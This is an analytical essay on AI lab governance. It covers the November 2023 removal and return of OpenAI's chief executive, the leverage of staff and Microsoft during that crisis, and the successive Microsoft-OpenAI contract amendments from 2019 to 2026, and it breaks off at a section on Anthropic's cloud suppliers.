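The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his removal at noon. The board publicly gave only one reason: Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit OpenAI within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned that night. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati.

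On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. They planned to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. The messages showed, as earlier accounts had not, that Microsoft had a plan ready a day before it announced one.

Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were also campaigning for Altman's return, and OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would not survive without him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that their duty could not be to let the company fail. Fried and Reiter cite a press report in which an unnamed director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever testified that Toner had said something like this, but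 more directly.

The remark alarmed the executives, but it was a defensible reading of the directors' duties. OpenAI had told every investor that its mission took precedence over profit, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not think the company was in them.

The board also looked for another way to keep OpenAI running. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. Toner seemed the most supportive of the directors, while Sutskever was "very unhappy about it". Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.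 Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft's contractual right to approve any merger may have been one of them.

A merger would have given the directors new managers and researchers to replace those who were leaving. Once it fell through, their alternatives were much worse. Two other technology executives also reportedly turned down the job of chief executive.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that it "firmly stands by its decision". That night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

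On Monday, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The best final count is 745 signatures, or about 97% of employees. Fried and Reiter use an early newspaper count of 700 out of 770, which was probably correct at the time, since people were still signing.

Murati signed the employees' letter, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed it. He wrote publicly that he "deeply regrets" his actions and threatened to quit, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that day.

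The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The old board won a few concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, although the staff had demanded that every director resign. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to its meetings.

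### Microsoft's part in choosing the new board

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Altman asked its executives which new directors they would accept. The court first released their text messages with the names blacked out, and a fuller version appeared during Nadella's testimony. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* lists many of the names. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, became a director a few months later. A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem.

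Musk's lawyers used these messages to argue that Microsoft had great influence over the nonprofit. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. The board was legally free to do so, and Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought appointing Summers was "too risky", but Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it".

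Still, the directors could hardly reach a deal without Altman, and he wanted to keep Microsoft's support. Microsoft's influence therefore probably worked through him. That influence may have kept Greene and Gordon off the board, although the messages do not show that the directors would otherwise have accepted either of them.

### What each side could withhold

| Party | What it could withhold | What it stood to lose |
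|---|---|---|
| The board | Altman's job and its own seats | The staff it needed to pursue the mission |
| Altman and Brockman | Their return, and their help in calming staff | Their positions at the company they had helped to found |
| Other staff | Their work | Unvested equity and a chance to sell some of it soon |
| Microsoft | Compute, future investment and job offers | Its investment and the source of the models in its products |
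| Thrive Capital and other investors | Money for the planned share sale | The value of the stakes they already held |

Microsoft depended on OpenAI almost as much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams. In the testimony, reported by GeekWire, he called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Cutting off OpenAI's compute would have damaged Microsoft's own products too.

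Nadella was also worried about where the staff might go. Courthouse News reported that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, Musk's AI company. In his deposition he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if the staff had gone to Microsoft's competitors. The offer therefore made sense for Microsoft even if it had no effect on the board.

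Nadella confirmed Microsoft's estimate that hiring the OpenAI team would have cost about $25 billion, including matching their unvested equity. That was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, and about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Stock market investors seem to have liked the plan anyway. Microsoft's market value rose by $63 billion after Nadella's announcement (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*), though some of this may just have reversed Friday's fall. Altman's return then gave Microsoft a working OpenAI without the expense of hiring its staff. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) argues that the company could hardly have done better.

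### Why nearly everyone signed

Money is the most obvious explanation. OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which gave them a share of future profits and worked much like ordinary equity. Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, an organised sale of staff shares to investors, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, an analyst's article written during the crisis, estimated that key employees each held units worth more than $10 million at about that valuation. The sale went ahead a few months after Altman returned, although the article had assumed it would not happen.

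Staff who hoped to sell had a good reason to want Altman back. Their threat to resign is harder to explain, since leaving would normally cost them their unvested units. Microsoft's offer may have removed their fear of that loss. Employees could not have known about the $25 billion estimate, but SemiAnalysis was already guessing that Microsoft would replace their lost units with its own shares. Employees who believed this would have expected to lose heavily only if they stayed at a shrinking OpenAI under Shear.

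There is little direct evidence of what employees were thinking. Sutskever said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what it had been worth. At the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, when the company was worth about $850 billion, so in 2023 he probably had at least several hundred million dollars at risk. He may have been telling the truth about his motives, but he was a director who had just led the dismissal, so his account is weak evidence of what motivated the other 744 people who signed.

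Loyalty to Altman best explains the first resignations. Pachocki and the others who left on Friday night resigned before Microsoft had made any offer and before they could know whether many colleagues would follow. Loyalty explains Murati's signature much less well, because she had complained about Altman for months and still did so in her testimony years later. People who doubted Altman's honesty could still want him back because they thought OpenAI would collapse without him.

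Sutskever said he reversed his position because he feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he described the reversal as "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). His opinion of Altman had not improved, so his changed vote is the clearest evidence in the case that the threat to leave worked as leverage.

The board's silence made the dismissal much harder to defend. The directors had a long memo of accusations, but employees saw only a sentence about candour. An internal message assured them that Altman had not committed any "malfeasance", which must have made his abrupt removal seem stranger. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said he never received one either, though he had an obvious interest in making the board look unreasonable. Sutskever had not expected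 employees "to feel strongly either way", so the directors may have seen no need to prepare a defence. Releasing the memo would also have exposed Murati, whom they had just asked to run the company.

A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees to wait. It might also have started an argument over second-hand evidence that the directors had not checked. It would probably have reduced the number of signatures, but I doubt it would have saved the board once the research leaders began to leave.

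Peer pressure probably affected later signers more than early ones. Early signers took a risk, because the board might have won. Once several hundred people had signed and Altman's return looked likely, refusing became the riskier choice. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Her claim is plausible, but she was defending her own decision, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. The signatures are weaker evidence of what employees wanted than a secret ballot would have been, because colleagues and managers could read the names.

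Microsoft's control of compute seems to have influenced events more by attracting researchers than by threatening OpenAI. No witness described Microsoft threatening to switch off OpenAI's machines, and Nadella spent part of the weekend assuring customers that their services would continue. Researchers who moved to Microsoft could expect enough computing capacity to continue their work. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and no other employer had the same rights to the existing models. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) cites testimony in which Nadella distinguished Microsoft's intellectual property rights from control of the company.

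These explanations are mostly compatible. Loyalty started the revolt, fear for the company and its equity gave most employees a common interest, and peer pressure probably led many of the rest to sign. With the board silent, employees had little reason not to sign. To measure how much each factor mattered, researchers would need to know when each person signed and how much equity they held.

### Whether either threat would have worked alone

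The staff had considerable leverage before Microsoft made its offer. Senior researchers had already resigned, many others had said they would, and executives had told the board that the company would not survive without Altman. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and let him return, but missed a deadline for doing so. Nadella's fear of losing people to Google or a new company also suggests that the staff had other places to go.

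Yet the board was still holding out on Sunday night, when it appointed Shear. It gave way two days after Microsoft announced its offer and one day after the letter. The timing fits the idea that the offer was decisive because it helped employees leave together. It also fits a simpler explanation, in which more people threatened to leave each day until the board gave up.

A staff revolt can succeed without a large company offering to hire everyone. In 2014, employees and customers of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, protested for several weeks after its owners removed the president, Arthur T. Demoulas, and he got his job back. Supermarket workers are easier to replace than AI researchers, but a supermarket also loses money as soon as customers stay away. OpenAI's staff would probably have won without Microsoft's offer, though more slowly and perhaps on terms that kept more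 of the old directors. Some of the best researchers might have joined competitors in the meantime.

Microsoft's offer would have been much weaker if most of the staff had not been willing to accept it. If only Altman, Brockman and a few researchers had accepted, Shear could have kept OpenAI going with most of its people. Microsoft could then have delayed supplying compute or refused to invest more, but either would have hurt a company its own products relied on. Microsoft also had no vote to replace the directors. It might have bargained for a better explanation or a seat on the board, but there is little reason to think it could have forced them to take Altman back.

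The staff's threat was therefore probably more important than Microsoft's offer, which made the threat faster and more credible. Microsoft need not have intended this, since Nadella could have made the same offer simply to limit his company's losses. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that he feared a mass departure would be bad for OpenAI "and obviously bad for Microsoft".

### What one crisis can establish

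The crisis proves that a board can have undisputed legal control of a lab and still be unable to carry out a decision that its staff oppose. We can't infer from one case how often this would happen, especially since the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had only 770 employees, who could organise in a day. Its main cloud provider could hire all of them and already had rights to its technology. A large share sale was weeks away, and the directors had neither explained their decision nor arranged for a lasting successor. A board that avoided those mistakes might have done better.

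The case is weaker evidence for the theory that superstakeholders push labs towards profit at the expense of safety. The staff behaved as the theory would predict, but the directors never told them the dismissal was about safety. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have acted for other reasons, including personal dislike. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not explain itself, with their jobs and savings at stake. Many who signed might have chosen differently if the board had asked them to support a specific safety measure that would delay a product.

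## Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

In 2023 Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff continued use of OpenAI's technology because of a contract the two companies first signed in 2019. They have renegotiated it several times since, and the successive versions show what each company could get from the other as OpenAI grew and found new suppliers.

Four terms of the contract matter most. Exclusivity limited where OpenAI could buy compute and which clouds could sell its models. A licence to OpenAI's intellectual property let Microsoft put the models into its own products, such as the assistant Copilot. A revenue share gave each company a percentage of some of the other's sales. Under the fourth term, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable mental work.

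Neither company has published the full contract. Their announcements give the main terms, and the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman* include some of the emails and memos behind them. Several important figures come only from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

### Before 2019

OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which supplied $50 million of computing in return for a $10 million commitment. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman negotiated what he called a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. He complained to Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the contract terms, especially OpenAI's promises to help with marketing. GeekWire found the emails among more than 200 documents from the lawsuit.

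Microsoft could also do without OpenAI in these years, so neither company could demand much of the other. In 2017 Microsoft declined to supply 10,000 servers for a project to beat the best human players at the video game *Dota 2*, and OpenAI went to Google instead. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, wanted the publicity but wrote that he would not "take a complete bath" to get it. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also worried that if Microsoft refused to expand the deal, OpenAI might go back to Amazon and criticise Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

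### The investments of 2019 to 2023

Microsoft's leaders changed their minds about OpenAI because they feared Google's lead in AI. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he studied how far ahead Google was in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising.

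A month later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the company to earn far more from selling cloud services to OpenAI than from the investment. She thought OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was too high to matter much, since it was "larger than 90% of public companies".

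The agreement also let Microsoft veto some of OpenAI's decisions. An OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists "Major Decisions", such as a merger, dissolution or change to the company's structure, that needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so OpenAI could not make any of these decisions without its consent.

OpenAI soon needed more money. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft a lot of money quickly. His offer to accept worse terms suggests that he had few other potential investors as large as Microsoft. Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more that March and another $10 billion in January 2023.

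The best evidence that this money changed OpenAI's decisions comes from 2022. Murati wrote in her notes that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see it before they could justify the next investment. OpenAI enlarged its sales team and expanded its business with large companies. Murati heard of the demand only through Altman, who may have exaggerated it to motivate people, but OpenAI's managers were still planning around what they thought their main investor wanted. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman that "sooner is best" for launching a paid version of ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of influence because Altman already hoped to launch it that month.

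Microsoft's leaders also felt dependent on OpenAI. In 2020 they discussed a public perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, but by April 2022 Nadella was worried that OpenAI would become the more powerful company. He wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to become more powerful than IBM. GeekWire reported that at the trial Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". The licence protected Microsoft by ensuring that it would still have models to sell if the partnership failed.

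In January 2023, Brad Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years. Nadella confirmed the numbers but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

| | Held before 2019 | Gained by 2023 | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI research that its executives thought was behind Google's | Exclusive supply of OpenAI's compute, a licence to its technology, a capped claim on its profits and a veto over major decisions | $13 billion in commitments, and scarce chips that its own AI teams could have used |
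| OpenAI | A free choice of cloud, but too little money for large training runs | Money and far more compute | Its choice of cloud, part of its future profits, and the freedom to merge or restructure without Microsoft's consent |

### How the AGI clause gave OpenAI leverage

OpenAI also had one strong source of leverage. Under the original terms, Microsoft would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) described this as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and said Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

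The clause probably began as a way to protect the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit, which was to make AGI benefit humanity. An exclusive commercial licence to AGI would have been hard to reconcile with that mission. But the definition of AGI was vague, so as the models improved, OpenAI could make a better case that they met it. Meanwhile, Microsoft was building products on models it might lose access to.

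OpenAI could benefit from the clause without using it. Declaring AGI would probably have led to a lawsuit over the term's meaning, while OpenAI still relied on Microsoft for most of its compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a declaration would cost Microsoft 100 but gain OpenAI only 60, because the dispute would destroy the other 40. If both companies put the chance of a declaration at 20%, the clause costs Microsoft 20 on average and is worth 12 to OpenAI. Both companies would then gain if Microsoft paid between 12 and 20 to remove the clause.

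A deal becomes harder if OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about the odds of AGI. If OpenAI puts the chance at 40%, the clause is worth 24 to OpenAI, which is more than Microsoft would pay. This may have been an obstacle, because OpenAI's leaders were publicly more confident than most people that AGI was near. Letting independent experts decide whether AGI has been reached helps, because Microsoft no longer has to guess when OpenAI might find it convenient to declare AGI.

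### January 2025: from exclusivity to first refusal

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, with a planned budget of $500 billion. Microsoft changed its contract with OpenAI the same day. It gave up the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity and accepted a right of first refusal, which let it match a rival's offer before OpenAI accepted it. GeekWire explained that this change allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle. Data Center Dynamics noted that Microsoft was a technology partner in Stargate but, unlike Oracle, was not funding it.

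Microsoft (2025) announced that it had "approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity", mainly for research and training. The wording shows that OpenAI still needed Microsoft's permission. OpenAI also committed to large new purchases of Azure services, but neither company disclosed the amount. Microsoft kept its licence, its revenue share and the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

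A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but it can still discourage competitors because a cloud provider has less reason to prepare a costly offer if Microsoft can take the deal on the same terms. To use the right, however, Microsoft had to match the offer, which meant finding the chips and the money. Microsoft lost very little by giving up exclusivity over capacity it did not want to build.

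| | Held before | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The exclusive right to supply new capacity | A large new Azure commitment, and a way to decline projects that it did not want to fund | Exclusivity on new capacity |
| OpenAI | No right to use another cloud without Microsoft's approval | Permission to build capacity for research and training, and to take offers that Microsoft would not match | A promise to spend more on Azure |

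### October 2025: the recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure. Microsoft had a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, so it could block this one. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the conversion.

OpenAI was also short of time, because an investment round led by SoftBank depended on it completing the conversion by the end of 2025, according to the documents that GeekWire reviewed. Microsoft could therefore block the investment by blocking the conversion. A long delay would hurt OpenAI's investors and staff more than Microsoft, and everyone would know this even if Microsoft never mentioned its veto.

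The companies disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft because it was exchanging a capped claim on profits for ordinary shares. A claim worth $90 billion, for example, would justify 60% of a company worth $150 billion but only about 25% of one worth $353 billion. The companies settled on 32.5%, which new investment reduced to about 27%. The final deal valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion.

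OpenAI (2025) set out the other terms. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft's licence to models and products now ran until 2032 and covered models developed after AGI, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". It did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. The API would stay exclusive to Azure until AGI, but OpenAI could sell its other products on any cloud.

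An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel confirmed one, the revenue share and Azure's exclusive right to the API would end. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft would keep the models its products depended on, so OpenAI could no longer take them away by declaring AGI.

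Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI, it would face a limit on training compute, but one far above the size of the largest systems then in use. The agreement therefore improved both companies' outside options, since OpenAI could look for other suppliers and Microsoft could develop a substitute for OpenAI's models.

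| | Held before | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A veto over restructuring, a capped claim on profits, a right of first refusal, and a licence that OpenAI could end by declaring AGI | About 27% of the shares with no cap, $250 billion of Azure sales, a licence until 2032, and the right to develop AGI itself | The right of first refusal, its consent to the new structure, and exclusivity for products other than the API |
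| OpenAI | The sole right to declare AGI, and a structure that put off investors | Its new legal form, the SoftBank money, and a free choice of compute supplier | The sole right to declare AGI, a large shareholding, and $250 billion of future spending |

### OpenAI's other suppliers

Six days after the recapitalisation, OpenAI signed a seven-year contract with AWS for $38 billion of compute. *Microsoft Secures $250B Azure Commitments While Oracle Lands $300B AI Cloud Deal* also reported OpenAI's far bigger contract with Oracle, worth $300 billion. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* reported that OpenAI had also begun to buy compute from Google and from CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

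Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on one compute provider three years earlier and that using several now gave it "resilience". OpenAI also had an interest in telling investors this. Two months later, the company sounded less confident in a document it gave prospective investors, warning that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*. This risk was more plausible than many that lawyers include in such documents, because a contract signed with Oracle in 2025 could not immediately replace capacity that Microsoft already had.

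### Amazon's investment and the threat to sue

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Quartz reported that OpenAI would add $100 billion to its AWS contract over eight years. AWS would also become the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that build and run AI agents.

The October agreement had not clearly settled where OpenAI could sell a product like Frontier. It kept the API on Azure but let OpenAI offer other products anywhere. Frontier is more than an API, but every agent running on it has to send requests to an OpenAI model. On 27 February, the day Amazon announced its investment, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that Azure remained the exclusive provider of "stateless" OpenAI APIs. A stateless API keeps no context between requests, so the customer's software has to resend it each time. Amazon and OpenAI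 were developing a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which would keep an agent's context between requests.

Jackson (2026) reports in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* that they said this system worked around the Microsoft contract. Microsoft held that all access to the models had to go through Azure. Both readings are plausible from the published terms. A court would have had to look at the contract's actual definitions, and perhaps at where the model ran when an agent on AWS sent it a request.

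On 18 March the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). TechSpot repeated a quotation from an unnamed Microsoft insider: "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it." Microsoft's public reply, quoted in Carey's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026), was milder and only cited the joint statement about stateless APIs.

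One insider's remark is weak evidence that Microsoft would have sued. The companies were still talking, according to BTW Media's chronology of the dispute, and leaking a threat can help a company get a better offer. A lawsuit would also have hurt OpenAI, and Microsoft owned more than a quarter of its shares. But OpenAI had reasons to settle too. It planned to list its shares, and even a lawsuit with a weak case could have delayed Frontier on AWS and worried investors.

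### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

The companies announced a new amendment on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) stated that it could now "serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider". The amendment removed the restriction on which Microsoft had based its objection to Frontier on AWS, and Microsoft never sued. Amazon later completed its $50 billion investment and held about 5% of OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report of 31 July cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

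OpenAI had also wanted more freedom for commercial reasons. Earlier in April its head of revenue, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that the original terms were an obstacle to reaching large companies, many of which already kept their data on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and gets its products first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030 at the same rate as before, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

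| | Held before | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An exclusive licence, the exclusive right to host the API, and an uncapped revenue share that would end at AGI | Payments until 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, and no further payments to OpenAI | Exclusivity, and any revenue share above the cap |
| OpenAI | A share of some of Microsoft's revenue, and the chance to stop its own payments by reaching AGI | The right to sell on any cloud, and a limit on what it owes | Its income from Microsoft, and the chance to stop paying early |

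The final phrase, about technology progress, ended the AGI clause's effect on payments. Both sides had reasons to agree. Microsoft no longer risked losing its payments if a panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, a risk that mattered more as the models improved. OpenAI could tell future shareholders the maximum it would owe. It also gave up much less than it would have before October 2025, when it lost the power to declare AGI alone.

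The announcement did not give the rate or the cap. According to Quartz, a source told CNBC that the rate was 20%. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion* (2026) attributes the $38 billion figure to a report in The Information, which also relied on one person. If both figures are right, OpenAI will stop paying once it has earned $190 billion in revenue subject to the share.

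Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* estimates that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion by 2030. This implies that OpenAI would owe Microsoft $135 billion without the cap, which at a 20% share requires revenue of $675 billion. OpenAI's revenue was just over $20 billion in 2025, so the estimate assumes very rapid growth. If revenue over the period were less than $190 billion, the cap would save OpenAI nothing. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will reach the cap around 2028 and that it could not cover its infrastructure obligations in time without the cap.

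On those forecasts, protection against AGI was not enough to compensate Microsoft for the cap. With the deal, Microsoft would receive a certain $38 billion. Without it, Microsoft would receive $30 billion if the panel verified AGI early and stopped the payments, and $135 billion if it did not. The certain $38 billion was therefore better only if Microsoft thought early verification was more than about 92% likely. Microsoft must therefore have valued something else in the deal, or expected much slower growth.

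### Since April

Neither company appears to have announced another amendment by early December 2026, but their business together has grown in the meantime. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reported from the annual accounts that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. In the next quarter, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. This was 11% of Microsoft's total revenue that quarter and more than it earned from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

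OpenAI is now free to use other cloud providers, but its spending with Microsoft has not yet fallen. It may be honouring its $250 billion commitment, or it may need every chip it can get. The figures combine compute spending with the revenue share, so they do not show how much OpenAI's use of Azure grew.

Around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose both sales and part of the value of its shares, and would have to find other tenants for very expensive data centres. Microsoft could still refuse to supply more compute, but doing so would now cost it far more than in 2019.

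### Lost leverage or a sale?

Microsoft can no longer decide where OpenAI gets its compute. Until January 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to use another cloud. It has since signed contracts worth more than $400 billion with Oracle and Amazon. Under the bargaining model described earlier, OpenAI should get better terms because its outside option has improved. The amendments mostly fit this prediction, since Microsoft gave up some exclusivity in every round and never regained any.

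Microsoft was usually paid for doing so, though. The October 2025 deal looks most like a sale. Microsoft bargained with its veto over restructuring just before OpenAI restructured, when the veto was worth most and OpenAI had a deadline. It came away with shares worth $135 billion and a very large order. It had invested less than $13 billion by then, so the shares were worth more than ten times what it had put in, mostly because OpenAI had grown. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's annual accounts, puts the amount paid in by June 2026 at $11.9 billion of the $13 billion promised.

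The April amendment looks more like a retreat by Microsoft. OpenAI had already sold Amazon the right to distribute Frontier, and Microsoft then had to choose between a lawsuit and a compromise. The known benefits to Microsoft seem small compared with the loss of exclusivity and a cap that may cost it tens of billions of dollars.

The retreat probably cost Microsoft less than it appears to have, for two reasons. First, The Information found that businesses bought more access to the models directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft, even while Microsoft was the only cloud selling them. The exclusive right may therefore have been worth less than Microsoft's efforts to preserve it suggested. Second, Microsoft was by then a large shareholder in OpenAI. If OpenAI saves $97 billion, a shareholder with a quarter of the company can expect its shares to gain about $24 billion in value. OpenAI's sales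 on Amazon's cloud help Microsoft in the same way.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, which makes Microsoft's 23% stake worth about $196 billion, so Microsoft now owns a smaller part of a more valuable company. Microsoft seems to have traded much of its power to block OpenAI's decisions for a larger share of the proceeds. It got its best deal in October 2025, while its veto still mattered, and had less bargaining power six months later.

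### What the public summaries leave out

The announcements appear accurate, but they can mislead by omission. In January 2025, Microsoft wrote that its access to OpenAI's technology would continue "for the duration of our contract through 2030", but did not mention that OpenAI could end access to future models sooner by declaring AGI. Microsoft also did not publicly disclose its 2021 investment until January 2023, so for almost two years outsiders underestimated how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

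The most important missing details concern the $250 billion commitment. The companies have not said how many years it covers, whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it does not use, or what happens if Microsoft delivers late. The commitment might be little more than a forecast if its terms are flexible, but strict terms would tie OpenAI to Azure almost as firmly as exclusivity did. If OpenAI pays more than the market rate, part of the $250 billion is in effect a payment for Microsoft's consent to the restructuring.

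It is also unclear what the revenue share covers and whether payments made before April 2026 count towards the cap. According to PitchBook, nobody outside the companies knows the terms after 2030. The companies did not say in their April announcement whether the AGI panel still has a role. Microsoft's access to research methods was due to end if the panel verified AGI, and the companies have not announced any change to that term. They also have not said whether Microsoft kept a veto over later changes to OpenAI's structure. A veto would be the most direct evidence of Microsoft's remaining power.

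OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, so the filing did not make its contract with Microsoft public. If it lists in 2027 as planned, it will have to publish a prospectus first. Anthropic's prospectus included many of its supply contracts as exhibits, and OpenAI's may do the same.

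## Anthropic's contracts with competing cloud providers

OpenAI started with one cloud provider and spent years bargaining for the right to use others. Anthropic has taken money and compute from Amazon and Google since 2023, and later added Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. If having several suppliers protects a lab from pressure, Anthropic should be well protected.

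### Suppliers that own shares

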